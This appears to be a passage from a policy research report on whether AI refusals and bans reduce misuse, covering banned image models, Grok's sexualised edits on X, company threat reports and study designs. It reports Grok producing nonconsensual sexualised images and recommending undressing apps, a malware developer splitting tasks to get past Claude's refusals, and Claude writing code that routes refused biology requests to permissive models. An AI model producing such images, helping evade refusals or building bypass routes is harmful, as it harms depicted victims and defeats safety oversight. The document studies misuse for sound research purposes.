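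Later research shows how easily models outlast a ban. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) reports 23,947 image models advertised for purposes that model-sharing sites prohibit or restrict. On 24 April 2025, the day after Civitai tightened its rules, at least 570 of these models, judging by the paper's percentages, appeared on an archive site that publishes no content policy. The number of new models on Civitai barely changed, from 451 in April to 446 in May.

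A small number of people probably copied these models to the archive in bulk, though Wang and colleagues call this a migration of models and suggest that developers were choosing a different platform. All 8,318 models they found on the archive came from another site, and just 424 accounts had uploaded the 3,820 backup files that they traced to Hugging Face. Copying a file takes much less effort than moving a community, so the deplatforming studies are a poor guide to how long a banned model will stay available.

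The steady number of new models on Civitai is weak evidence of how the ban on imitating real people affected uploads, because only 935 of the 23,947 models, or 4%, were advertised for that purpose. Civitai also introduced the ban during May, so that month's total can't show its full effect. The researchers' data run to May 2026, so models that Civitai had deleted by then are probably missing from both months' totals.

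Wang and colleagues also found 997 models that Civitai had removed but that people could still get through the archive. Cui and colleagues followed links that 4chan users posted and identified 1,451 pornographic models, nearly all shared through one archive. Of the models on that archive, 63% had disappeared from their original site at least once but were still available.

Neither study could include deleted models that nobody had copied, so they show that many banned models survive, but not what share. The 63% could be high simply because people share archive links when the original has gone.

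Even if Civitai had removed every copy, many victims would have gained little protection. In Cui and colleagues' data, 98.6% of the pornographic models built to imitate a specific person imitated female celebrities, but 56% of the sexual images and videos showed people who weren't celebrities. (The program that distinguished celebrities from other people was right 88% of the time in a test, so the 56% is approximate.) Someone targeting a classmate doesn't need a model of her, because newer tools can undress or animate her from a single photo.

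Skill still limits what people can do with these tools. Cui and colleagues found that only 22.6% of requests on the 4chan section got an answer, and that a small group of active producers made many of the images. Many of the people asking presumably couldn't make the images themselves, even though the models were free. A ban that makes models harder to find could therefore stop some people, especially if it discourages the producers they rely on.

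Kamachee and colleagues argue that obstacles like these reduce harm even when they can't prevent it. They compare two image generators released in 2022. OpenAI kept DALL-E 2 closed, filtered requests and images, and suspended suspicious users. Four months later, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion as an open-weight model with a filter that users could easily turn off. Kamachee and colleagues know of no successful large-scale use of DALL-E 2 to make sexual images of particular people, but people widely used versions of Stable Diffusion for this. The restrictions seem to have limited this use of DALL-E 2, but they may not have reduced the total number of such images, because a less restricted generator was soon available.

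### Grok's restrictions on X

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has a public account on X, formerly Twitter. In 2025, anyone could reply to a photo on X and ask Grok to edit it, and Grok would post the result publicly. On 31 December 2025, Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini, and requests rose sharply. According to Conger and colleagues, Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's post and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after. Of those 4.4 million, they estimate that at least 1.8 million were sexualised images of women.

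On 8 January, X limited the tool's image generation to paying users. On 14 January, it announced a block on editing real people into revealing clothing, which applied to paying users too, according to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026).

AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) has the best before-and-after figures. In a sample of 20,000 images that Grok posted between 25 December and 1 January, 53% showed people in minimal clothing. By 13–14 January, the share was below 10%. Conger and colleagues say the limit to paying users also significantly reduced the total number of images, but give no figure. Together, these changes suggest the number of images of people in minimal clothing on X fell by well over 80% from its peak.

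It is less clear which restriction caused the fall. The share dropped below 10% at about the time X announced the block, so X may have started filtering requests earlier, or free users may have asked for sexualised images more often than paying ones. The block was also incomplete. Conger and colleagues found that Grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis afterwards but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

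Requests also fell sharply. Institute for Strategic Dialogue researchers found over 428,000 posts between November and the end of March asking Grok to change a woman's clothes or appearance. Most of them came between the end of December and 11 January, at a rate of at least 15,000 a day. The rate fell to about 1,200 a day in February (over 33,000 posts) and about 500 a day in March (over 15,000 posts).

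People may have stopped asking because Grok stopped complying or because the trend passed. Most of the requests came before X announced the block, although some came after X had limited the tool to paying users. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* predicted that requests would "probably peter out as the trend dissipates". X acted at the height of a sudden surge, so the before-and-after comparison has the same weakness as studies of extremist bans imposed just after a spike in activity. Indicator also noted that adult performers were asking Grok to undress their own pictures to get attention, so some of the lost activity wasn't misuse.

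People still posted about 48,000 requests in February and March, after Grok appeared to have stopped complying. The counts don't show whether these came from a small number of people trying repeatedly or many people trying once.

### Where Grok's users went

No study has tracked whether the people who made these requests moved to other tools. The easiest alternative was Grok's own app and website, where the restrictions on X did not apply. Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports a test by nine Reuters reporters, who gave the chatbot clothed photos of themselves and each other and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions. They often told it that the person pictured had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82%) in mid-January and 29 of 43 (67%) in late January, a fall that could be due to chance.

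ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused all of the reporters' requests, so someone who took the same simple request to another well-known chatbot would probably have been refused again. But a user who moved from X to Grok's website could often get what they wanted, and sometimes something worse. AI Forensics analysed 2,000 conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity. This content was much more explicit than what Grok had posted on X. The analysis doesn't show how many of the users had come from X, because people were already making such content on the website before the restrictions.

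Websites and apps that undress people in photos are another alternative. Institute for Strategic Dialogue researchers found 181 websites offering such images. Together, the sites averaged over 40 million unique visitors a month from December to March. The published average isn't broken down by month, so it can't show whether visits rose after X restricted Grok.

The ten most visited sites in the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's study had 161 million visits from December to February, or about 54 million a month. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* reports just over 10 million visits to ten leading sites in October 2025. The two figures aren't comparable because the Institute also counted face-swapping and general photo-editing tools that people can misuse, so the fivefold difference isn't evidence that Grok's users moved to undressing sites. Links on X brought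 the Institute's top ten about 1.3 million visits, less than 1% of their total, but that figure excludes people who typed in an address or used a search engine.

A few signs suggest that some users looked for replacements. Patane, in *(Don’t) Look at This Photograph*, found people on X asking Grok which undressing app was best. Grok, which had stopped making the images itself, named several apps and linked to them. Patane couldn't tell whether the people asking wanted the images or were trying to advertise the apps.

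Many users of these tools may not depend on any single one. The Decoder's *Nudifying bots, deepfakes and automated archives* summarises an AI Forensics study of 2.8 million Telegram messages, which found people in Italian and Spanish groups sharing links to undressing bots as well as prompts for Grok and Gemini. They would find it easy to switch tools. But they are much more committed than someone who joined in after seeing Musk's post, so they are a poor guide to what most of Grok's users did.

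Even if everyone had switched to a private tool, the harm would have been different. AI Forensics found that 95% of posts mentioning Grok were replies to someone else's post, so a woman and her followers could see the altered picture directly below the original. Someone who makes an image in a private app may never show it to anyone, but they could also make a more explicit one and send it to the woman's colleagues, and researchers monitoring X would not see it.

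The speed of the surge is the best reason to doubt that everyone switched to other tools. Undressing sites were already easy to find in 2025, but the number of images Grok posted rose 14-fold within days of Musk's post. Some users had probably used other tools before and moved to Grok because it was easier. Many others had apparently not cared enough to look for a dedicated site, and they are the most likely to have stopped when Grok no longer complied.

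## What records of AI misuse for crime and terrorism can show

People who want a chatbot's help with fraud, hacking or an attack usually ask in private, unlike those who asked Grok to edit photos on X. Outsiders learn about these private requests from four main kinds of record, each of which covers only the people someone noticed.

| Record | Who collects it | What counts as a case | What it tends to miss |
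|---|---|---|---|
| Threat reports | AI companies | Accounts the company found and banned | People who went to another company or ran an open-weight model |
| Incident databases | Researchers and campaign groups | A reported crime or plot involving AI | Cases where the AI use never became public |
| Court cases | Police and prosecutors | AI use that appears in the evidence against someone | People the police never caught, and recent crimes |
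| Criminal forums | Researchers who archive the posts | A post about an AI tool | People who read but don't post |

### Reports by AI companies

AI companies see more of this misuse than anyone else, and some publish reports on it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) says that the company had disrupted and reported over 40 networks since February 2024. Google publishes similar reports. One of the most detailed is *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It covers December 2025 to August 2026, and its cases range from Russian spies to a network of fake dating apps.

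Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable or new, and says they aren't typical. If half the offenders in a report like this came back after a ban, that wouldn't mean half of all banned offenders come back.

How companies find cases also affects who appears in their reports. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists the company's sources as its detection tools, its enforcement team, outside partners and public information. Careless people are probably easier to find through any of these. OpenAI linked the malware developers in *Cyber Operation* (2025) to Russian-speaking criminal groups because they had posted evidence of their work on Telegram. In OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), a scam worker in Cambodia asked ChatGPT for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer".

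### What people did after a refusal

In mid-October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. The campaign had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. OpenAI could connect the refusal to the later campaign because the user came back. If the user had taken the report elsewhere, they would have appeared to have given up after the refusal.

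The case looks like complete displacement, but the user already had a six-part plan when they asked for help, so ChatGPT might not have added much. OpenAI also doesn't say whether another AI model helped with the planning, though the user's other reports mentioned Chinese models running on local machines. The campaign had little visible effect, and the YouTube videos OpenAI found had fewer than ten views each.

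Other people got around a refusal without leaving the platform. In one of Anthropic's cases, Claude refused to produce a weekly report for Chinese security officials on possible unrest. After further prompting, it wrote guidance that named ten private citizens for the authorities to "control". In another case, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer. The developer then split the work into smaller tasks, which Claude refused less consistently, and used Claude to build a program that records what people type. A test that used only the openly malicious requests would have found a 90% refusal rate and missed the smaller tasks that got through.

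The clearest example of switching to another company's model comes from biology. In May 2026, Anthropic's filters blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, in ways that could make it spread more easily and evade the immune system. The request came through a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. The platform's developer had set it up to use a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse.

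An automatic fallback makes *s*, the share of refused people who switch, close to 100%, and some users may never learn that the first model refused. The refusal's effect then depends on how much worse the competitor's model is at the task, which Anthropic doesn't report. Anthropic also doesn't claim that these scientists intended harm, so this may not have been misuse in the sense used here. But the same fallback would work for someone who did intend harm.

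A second biology case had a better outcome. A researcher planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, using only two of Anthropic's weakest models. Filters on the stronger models block this kind of work. Anthropic judged that the researcher got mostly clerical help, and much less help than a stronger model would have given. If that's right, the refusals reduced uplift even though the researcher carried on. However, Anthropic was judging its own safeguards, and it couldn't see whether the researcher took the harder questions to another company's model.

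### What people did after a ban

Anthropic banned the accounts behind the chikungunya platform and worked with partners to take down the networks that connected it to Claude. The operator returned within days and was using new accounts under new identities within weeks. The developer then changed the platform to send biology questions directly to more permissive models. A test checked that Claude never received prompts it would normally reject. Claude wrote much of the code for this because the developer had described the job as fixing excessive refusals.

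OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a similar case, a Russian influence operation that the company exposed in October 2024 and found using its models again a year later. The operation also used other companies' tools to make videos.

Some people prepare for bans. One man in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake political news. A French-speaking hacker ran a month-long campaign against European political organisations entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model. Activity on a stolen key appears to come from the legitimate customer, and cancelling one key does little to stop someone who has a supply of them.

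A ban can also come too late. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a surveillance system covering roughly 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. Anthropic banned the account, but the finished system runs on local computers with local AI models, so the ban didn't affect it.

In other cases, the banned user may be easy to replace. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a Cambodian scam network. Some users' conversations referred to debts, detention and escape attempts, which suggests traffickers had forced some of the workers to run the scams. Banning a worker's account doesn't remove the people in charge, and OpenAI says effective action has to target the criminal organisations as well.

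These reports miss banned users who came back without the company noticing, which makes bans look more effective than they are. But they also include few people who quit, because quitting leaves nothing to investigate, and that makes bans look less effective. The reports can't show which error is larger.

### Using several models

OpenAI said in October 2025 that it was increasingly disrupting people who appeared to use more than one AI model. People often use different models for different jobs, so this may not be evidence of displacement.

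A Chinese studio, for example, ran more than 20 fake dating apps on which Claude played over 4,700 invented people and talked to at least 25,000 real ones in two weeks. Another company's model suggested replies for the paid human workers, and a third model edited the profile pictures. Claude stayed in character in nearly all the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, because the instructions looked like those for an ordinary companion app, so refusals were not the reason the studio used the other models.

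A case counts as displacement only if the second model does work that the first one refused, or that the user could no longer get after a ban. The chikungunya platform meets this test, and a Kenyan case might. In the Kenyan case, OpenAI told Anthropic about banned users who had returned to ChatGPT, and the tip led Anthropic to someone mass-producing political tweets with Claude. But Anthropic doesn't say whether OpenAI had banned this person, or which model they used first.

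### Why the number of bans can rise

An increase in banned accounts could mean more misuse, but it could also mean better detection, more users or more accounts per offender. The following figures are for an invented provider.

| What changed | Users | Offenders per million users | Share caught | Accounts per offender | Banned accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 million | 10 | 20% | 1 | 200 |
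| More users | 200 million | 10 | 20% | 1 | 400 |
| More misuse | 100 million | 20 | 20% | 1 | 400 |
| Better detection | 100 million | 10 | 40% | 1 | 400 |
| More accounts each | 100 million | 10 | 20% | 2 | 400 |
| Less misuse, much better detection | 100 million | 5 | 80% | 1 | 400 |

Bans double in every row after the first, including the one where misuse has halved. A provider knows how many users it has and can estimate how many accounts belong to the same person, but it doesn't know what share of offenders it catches, so it can't work out how many offenders there are.

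The number of accounts per offender varies so much that a single campaign could make up most of a year's total. Anthropic linked nine accounts to a Russian team building software for attack drones, but eight of them had done only ordinary freelance work. Anthropic also says the Chinese company Alibaba used nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities, and quickly moved to a second set when Anthropic banned the first.

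Risk ratings of banned accounts are also hard to interpret. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) analysed 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic rated 33% of the offenders as medium risk or higher on its scoring system in the first six months, and 56% in the next six.

Offenders may well have become more dangerous, since the models they used had improved. But the 832 accounts were only those with enough detail to analyse. If Anthropic got better at recognising complex attacks, or began recording more about them, the high-risk share would have risen even if offenders had not changed.

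### Criminal forums and the market for access

Forum members discuss which tools work, so their posts can include things a provider never sees, such as a complaint about a refusal followed by advice on what to use instead. The Cambridge Cybercrime Centre, a British research group, archives posts from these forums for researchers. Researchers can learn from the posts which substitutes people know about, but the posts are much less useful for measuring how many people switch, because a few enthusiasts can write most of them and sellers have a reason to exaggerate what their tools can do.

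Even an honest post about which model someone used can be wrong. Anthropic found a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that claimed to sell cheap access to Claude but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model. The group's software also stole customers' Anthropic login details, which the group sold to other resellers.

The trade in stolen access is some evidence that criminals don't consider open-weight models as good as Claude. They can download those models for free, yet some go to considerable trouble to get Claude. One Russian-speaking criminal tried more than a dozen ways of reaching an unreleased Claude model, attacking about thirty AI companies in four days, and failed every time. But criminals also want stolen keys because they can sell them or use them to run large jobs at the victim's expense.

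### Plots and attacks that involved AI

Tech Against Terrorism, the London non-profit that tested how models respond to terrorist requests, also tracks real plots and attacks. By July 2026 it had recorded more than 30 in which people used AI as an operational assistant. These cases involved at least 11 AI tools and were linked to more than 70 deaths.

The recorded deaths occurred in attacks where someone used AI, and many or all of them might have happened without it. The number of tools doesn't show that attackers switched between them, because each attacker may have used only one.

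As more people use AI, it will turn up in more criminal cases even if it has no effect on crime. Suppose 40% of young adults regularly use a chatbot. If 100 young adults plan attacks and use chatbots at the same rate as others their age, about 40 of them will have a chatbot history. Some will have asked a chatbot about their plans, just as earlier attackers used search engines and maps. To show that AI made a difference, investigators would need to find help from it that the attacker used and could not easily have got another way.

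The fact that an influence operation used AI doesn't show that AI contributed much to its impact. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) summarises a report that OpenAI published in October. OpenAI rated one Russian operation in Latin America at level 5 on a six-point scale of impact, the highest rating of any operation it had disrupted. But the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to a superior, and in most cases OpenAI didn't see them using it to make the campaign's content.

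An earlier case comes close to a natural experiment. A user linked to a Russian propaganda network had ChatGPT write seven tweets from one prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on different X accounts. The most popular got over 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least popular got 57 views on an account with 827. AI wrote both tweets, so AI use can't explain the difference in their reach.

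In other cases AI probably did matter. The French-speaking hacker with the stolen keys gained access to at least 14 of 42 targets and built a search engine for looking up people linked to a political movement by name. Anthropic says that campaigns like this would until recently have needed several skilled people. That is plausible for work that is mostly writing code and processing data, but it is the company's judgement, because nobody knows what this person could have done without AI.

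A chatbot can also help someone over a long conversation by correcting small misunderstandings or helping them overcome their doubts. Each message might look unimportant on its own, so looking only for one decisive answer could miss this help. Refusing to answer the most dangerous question would not prevent it.

Court cases can provide better evidence about individuals than the companies' reports do. Police who seize someone's devices may find searches, chats with several AI models and signs of what the person did after a refusal. But prosecutors include what helps prove the charge, which may not be what a researcher needs. Trials also happen months or years after the crime, so today's cases often involve older models.

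### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at a school. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 because of violent content. Staff had considered telling the police, but the company decided the case did not meet its threshold for doing so. After the attack, OpenAI said it had found a second account belonging to the same person.

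The ban therefore didn't even keep the attacker off ChatGPT. Anthropic had the same problem with the chikungunya platform, though opening a second account takes no special skill.

Keeping the attacker off ChatGPT might not have prevented the shooting either, because someone with a gun and a reason to attack may not need a chatbot. The warning may have been the most valuable thing OpenAI had in June 2025, and a ban alone doesn't pass it on to anyone. Nobody can know whether a report to the police would have stopped the attack. Reporting every user who writes about violence would also overwhelm the police with cases involving novelists, gamers and people in distress.

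The case is strong evidence that a ban can fail to keep someone off a service. But we can't infer much from it about how often bans prevent violence, because a banned user who lost interest and never attacked anyone would not be in the news.

### The missing count of attempts

These records show that some people reword refused requests, return after bans or move to another company's model, and that people can automate the move. Refusals and bans therefore don't always stop determined users. The records don't show how common any of this is, because they don't include the number of people who tried.

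Suppose a provider documents ten people who moved to another model after a refusal. The case studies would read the same whether it had refused 20 people with harmful aims or 10,000. If it had refused 20, at least half of them switched, but if it had refused 10,000, the share who switched could be anywhere from 0.1% to nearly everyone.

A useful count would cover distinct people with harmful aims, including those who stopped after one attempt. The number of refusals is a poor substitute, because one person can trigger dozens in an evening and legitimate users trigger many too. People who stopped after one attempt are the hardest to identify, because a single refused question gives little evidence of why someone asked it.

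Anthropic has published one figure that comes closer. The company searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Unlike a selection of notable cases, the search covered a fixed period and a defined group of users, so repeating it could show whether the number was changing. But the count includes only activity that Anthropic could see and link to those institutions. A research group that moved to an open-weight model after a refusal would disappear from the next count, just like one that had abandoned its project.

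## How a study could show that refusals reduce misuse

Researchers can check whether total harm falls more where refusals are stricter than in similar places where they aren't, a method similar to one used to study anti-refugee incidents in Germany. The total has to include harm done with other tools. Case records can't show how many people gave up after a refusal, but this comparison doesn't require identifying each of them.

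### Deplatforming designs applied to refusals

| Event | Affected group | Comparison group | Outcome | Main threat to validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A provider makes refusals stricter in some countries first | Users in those countries | Users in countries still waiting | Reports of harm in each country | Something else changes in the early countries at the same time |
| A model refuses someone in a panel that tracks several AI services | Members who got a refusal | Members who made similar requests and got an answer | Whether they gave up, reworded or switched | People planning harm are unlikely to join |
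| A model suddenly becomes unavailable | Its regular users | Users of a similar model that stayed available | Use of other models, and reports of harm | Users lose help with everything, not only with dangerous tasks |
| A provider makes refusals stricter everywhere at once | Places where many people use the model | Places where few people do | Fraud reports or abusive images in each place | The two kinds of place differ in other ways |

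The last design is the one that researchers used for NetzDG, with use of an AI model in place of AfD followers.

The first design could follow a study of a petition website. Change.org gave users in the United States, Britain and Canada an AI writing tool eleven weeks before users in Australia. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) compares how petitions changed in Australia and the other three countries during those weeks. It draws on 1.5 million petitions and checks that the countries had followed similar trends before the tool existed. With the tool, the typical petition became about 50% longer, but petitions were no more likely to get a comment or ten signatures.

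A study of refusals would need equally precise dates. Change.org tested the tool on some users for 26 weeks before the full launch, and Corpus and colleagues had to exclude that period because they didn't know who had access. It also matters why an AI company introduces refusals in some countries first. If it starts where misuse has just surged, misuse may fall there even without refusals, just as extremist activity may fall after a spike even without a ban.

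This design works better for harms where the offender and the victim live in the same country. Someone who makes fake sexual images of a classmate usually lives near the victim, so any fall in victims' reports would appear in the country where refusals became stricter. But a scam worker in Cambodia may target people in a dozen other countries, so victims' reports wouldn't show where the model had refused to help.

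Researchers could use a panel like the one in the Parler study to measure what people do straight after a refusal. Members would agree to let software record their use of several chatbots. If a filter scores requests and blocks those above a cut-off, researchers could compare what members do after requests that scored just above it and just below it. Those requests should be much alike apart from the refusal, so this would be fairer than comparing all refused members with everyone else, because refused requests tend to be more dangerous. Even a large panel might include nobody planning serious harm, so it would mainly show how ordinary people react to refusals.

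When a service disappears, researchers can also look for signs of switching without following individuals. *Beyond Code* (2025) studied software developers during Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT. If many of them had switched to GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, the ban should have had less effect on projects that Copilot covered. The effects were similar whether or not Copilot covered the project, so the study found no evidence of substantial switching. A study of refusals could check for switching in the same way, by testing whether misuse falls least in the tasks that open-weight models do well.

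All of these studies would have to be quick, because a new model released halfway through could change both what users lose when a model refuses and how good the substitutes are. Bengio and colleagues partly blame the lack of evidence about safeguards on how fast companies develop and release models, which makes realistic testing difficult.

### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

The best recent example of a sudden loss of access began on 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Claude Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted partners, for defending computer systems.

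The US government then ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past some of Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 pm. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it turned off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available, and Fable returned on 1 July.

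In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) used the withdrawal to study software developers. Anthropic's coding tool can label each code change with the model that helped write it. Hua used these labels on GitHub, a site where developers share code, to see which models 297 Fable users worked with. In the three days before the withdrawal, 82% of their labelled changes named Fable. During the withdrawal, 75% named Opus 4.8, the strongest Claude model still available.

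Hua compared these developers with 8,908 others who had used Opus 4.8 but never Fable. Access to Fable raised the share of code changes accepted within a week by an estimated 1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.4 to +4.3). Fable users also proposed about as many changes per day during the withdrawal (5.0) as before Fable's release (4.8) or after its return (5.2).

So most people switched, and the substitute seems to have worked about as well. But acceptance is a weak test of quality, because in a sample of accepted changes, 95% had been accepted by the developers who wrote them. Fable users were also having about 93% of their changes accepted before Fable existed, so there was little room for improvement. Most of these developers were going back to a tool they knew after only three days with the new one. Hua suggests that the older model could already handle the tasks they gave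 it. The result fits the earlier point that refusals achieve little when a weaker model can do the job, but it doesn't show what happens with tasks that only the strongest model can do.

Hua's labels also can't reveal who moved to another company's model. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026) looked for this in data from OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to hundreds of models through one account. Anthropic's share of traffic fell from 20.7% in the week of Fable's release to 17.6% in the last full week of the withdrawal. Over the same period, the share of GLM, a family of Chinese open-weight models, rose from zero to 6.7%. (The zero seems to leave out an older GLM model, whose daily figures work out to nearly 2% of traffic.)

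The article concludes that GLM took most of the share Anthropic lost, but the timing suggests that the withdrawal wasn't the main reason. GLM traffic had averaged about 63 billion tokens (the pieces of text that models process) a day. In the three days after the withdrawal it was 42, 36 and 50 billion, though two of those days were a weekend. It jumped to 262 billion on 16 June, when GLM's developer announced a new model. Anthropic's traffic was higher in the last full week of the withdrawal, at 5.6 trillion tokens, than in the week before Fable's release, when it was about 4.6 trillion.

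Spending data also show no large loss of customers. *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*, which uses records from the business payments company Ramp, reports that the share of US businesses paying Anthropic rose by 1.4 points in June, to 42.4%. A business counts as a customer even if it halves its spending, so this measure would miss a partial shift. *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* (Hammond, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue growth did suffer in June, largely because of the government's action. Few businesses came to rely on Fable even after it returned. It made up only 6% of the tokens they bought from Anthropic over the following month, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*.

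None of these sources separates misuse from ordinary use. Anthropic could try to do so by comparing accounts that used Fable between 9 and 12 June with similar accounts that used only Opus 4.8. It could count how many requests its filters flagged per account on the remaining models, and check whether police or security companies later linked any of these accounts to attacks.

Such a study would probably find very little. Three days is too short to establish how much misuse was normal, and attackers may not have lost much when Fable was withdrawn. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon's researchers got Fable to show how to exploit one software flaw, and that every other model Anthropic tested could do the same, including several much weaker ones. Anthropic had an interest in showing that the order was unnecessary, but if the report is right, someone who lost Fable could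 have done that task with a weaker model.

### Why losing a model differs from being refused

Withdrawing a model affects every user and every task, so nearly all the people who switch have ordinary work to do. Their behaviour shows how easy it is to change models, but not how people with harmful aims react to a refusal. A withdrawal also doesn't warn anyone personally. A user who is refused may worry about a ban or the police, while Fable's users could blame the government.

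A study would have to distinguish refusals that leave the user with a weaker answer from those that leave the user with none, because the same filter can produce both. In Anthropic's own apps, when a filter blocks a request to Fable, the user is notified and a weaker Claude model answers instead. Software that connects directly to Fable may get no answer at all. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) recorded 1,945 refusals through a direct connection, and no other model answered in any of those cases. Fable refused 1,115 of the 1,122 questions about diagnosing rare diseases.

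Fable's return also changed more than the model's availability. The model came back with a stricter filter that also blocked more harmless coding requests, and during the first week many subscribers could use it for only half of their weekly allowance. If misuse had changed after the return, researchers couldn't have told whether the model, the filter or the limit caused it.

The filter change on 7 August would make a better study of refusals, because the model stayed the same. Fable had launched with a filter that blocked almost all biology questions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a more precise filter that reduced the number of biology requests passed to a weaker model by about 85% in testing. Researchers with access could compare accounts that the old filter had often blocked with accounts that other filters had often blocked, and see whether the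 first group reworded fewer questions, stayed longer or used Fable more. The study would need this comparison group because accounts picked for having many blocked requests in July would probably have fewer in August anyway. The new filter still blocks dangerous questions, so the study would measure how much refusals burden legitimate users, not how much misuse they prevent.

### What a company could randomise

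Random assignment solves many of these problems, because chance decides who gets which treatment, and it can be done on a large scale. *Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread* (Jahani, Kolic and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial on 73,136 X users in Nigeria who had engaged with ethnic hate. For 20 weeks, X could show a random half of them a 42-second video in which Nigerian celebrities encouraged better behaviour. To limit contact between the two groups, the researchers put users who often mentioned each other into clusters and assigned most of each cluster to the same group.

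Hate posts fell by 2.5% relative to the control group. Only 45.8% of users in the treatment group received a video, so the estimated effect on those people was 2.5/0.458, or about 5.5%. About three-quarters of the reduction lasted for the next four months.

People's total posting fell by 4.6%, so the videos may have made them post less overall rather than less hatefully. The videos had no clear effect on the more hateful half of users, and the study didn't measure what people posted on other sites. It also tested messages, not removals. But it shows that a large trial can detect a change of a few percent in a common harm.

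An AI company could easily run a trial of this size, but it couldn't ethically switch off refusals of dangerous requests for a random half of its users. The people most at risk would be potential victims, who never agreed to take part. Researchers could find a difference only if some attacks succeeded, and a single success might do more harm than the findings could prevent. Hong and colleagues turned off the models' safety filters in their laboratory trial, but only for volunteers doing safe tasks under supervision.

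Other variations carry much less risk:

- Everyone gets the same refusal, but some people also see a warning, an explanation or a link to a helpline. Google's change to its warning about child abuse images, which it made without random assignment, shows the kind of wording a trial could test.
- A company that needs several months to introduce a new protection against a minor harm could choose the order at random. If the harm is severe, everyone should get the protection as soon as possible.
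- Anthropic blocks some requests that are almost certainly harmless, as a "safety margin" around the dangerous ones. It could have given the more precise biology filter to a random half of users first. This isn't completely free of risk, because the margin also catches some attempts to get round the safeguards.

Hiding refusals from a random group of users could show whether people switch because they know they have been refused, but it would deceive legitimate users. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic limited Fable's help with developing advanced AI models without telling the users affected, then apologised and made the safeguard visible.

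### A sample size for a common harm

Suppose a model writes fake reviews of local businesses for anyone who asks, and its provider decides to make it refuse. The provider introduces the refusals in a random half of its regions three months before the others. Review sites count the fake reviews in every region, whichever tool wrote them.

For example, an average region might have 400 fake reviews in three months, 120 of them written by this model. If refusals stop 80% of those 120, *A*, the change in reviews written by this model, is −96. If people then produce half of those 96 with another model or by hand, *B*, the change in reviews from other sources, is +48. The net effect is −48, a fall of 12%.

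The number of fake reviews also varies between regions for unrelated reasons. Suppose its standard deviation is 120, even after the researchers adjust for earlier differences. To have an 80% chance of detecting a net effect of size *d* at the usual 5% significance level, the number of regions needed in each group is:

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 120²/*d*²

The 1.96 and 0.84 add up to the 2.8 standard deviations used earlier for terrorist attacks.

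| Displaced share | Net fall in fake reviews | Regions needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96 (24%) | 25 |
| 50% | 48 (12%) | 98 |
| 75% | 24 (6%) | 392 |

If half of the blocked activity moves elsewhere, the net effect is halved and a trial needs four times as many regions to detect it. Researchers who didn't account for this might use only 25 regions in each group. Their trial would then have only about a 29% chance of detecting the real reduction, and they might wrongly conclude that refusals don't work.

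The study also has to detect misuse equally well whichever tool people use. If review sites recognise human-written fake reviews more easily than AI-written ones, the number detected could rise when people switch from AI to writing their own, even while the true number falls.

Catastrophes are too rare for a trial that randomises individual users to show whether refusals prevent them. Suppose that, without refusals, one user in 100 million would cause a catastrophe in a given year, and that refusals would prevent a fifth of these catastrophes. A year-long trial would need about 35 billion users in each group to detect that effect.

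### Controlled uplift trials

For rare harms, researchers can instead measure parts of the process. The earlier formula for misuse avoided depends partly on *p*, the chance of success with the first model, and *q*, the chance with a substitute. Uplift trials can estimate both by giving volunteers harmless tasks that require skills similar to those needed for the dangerous ones.

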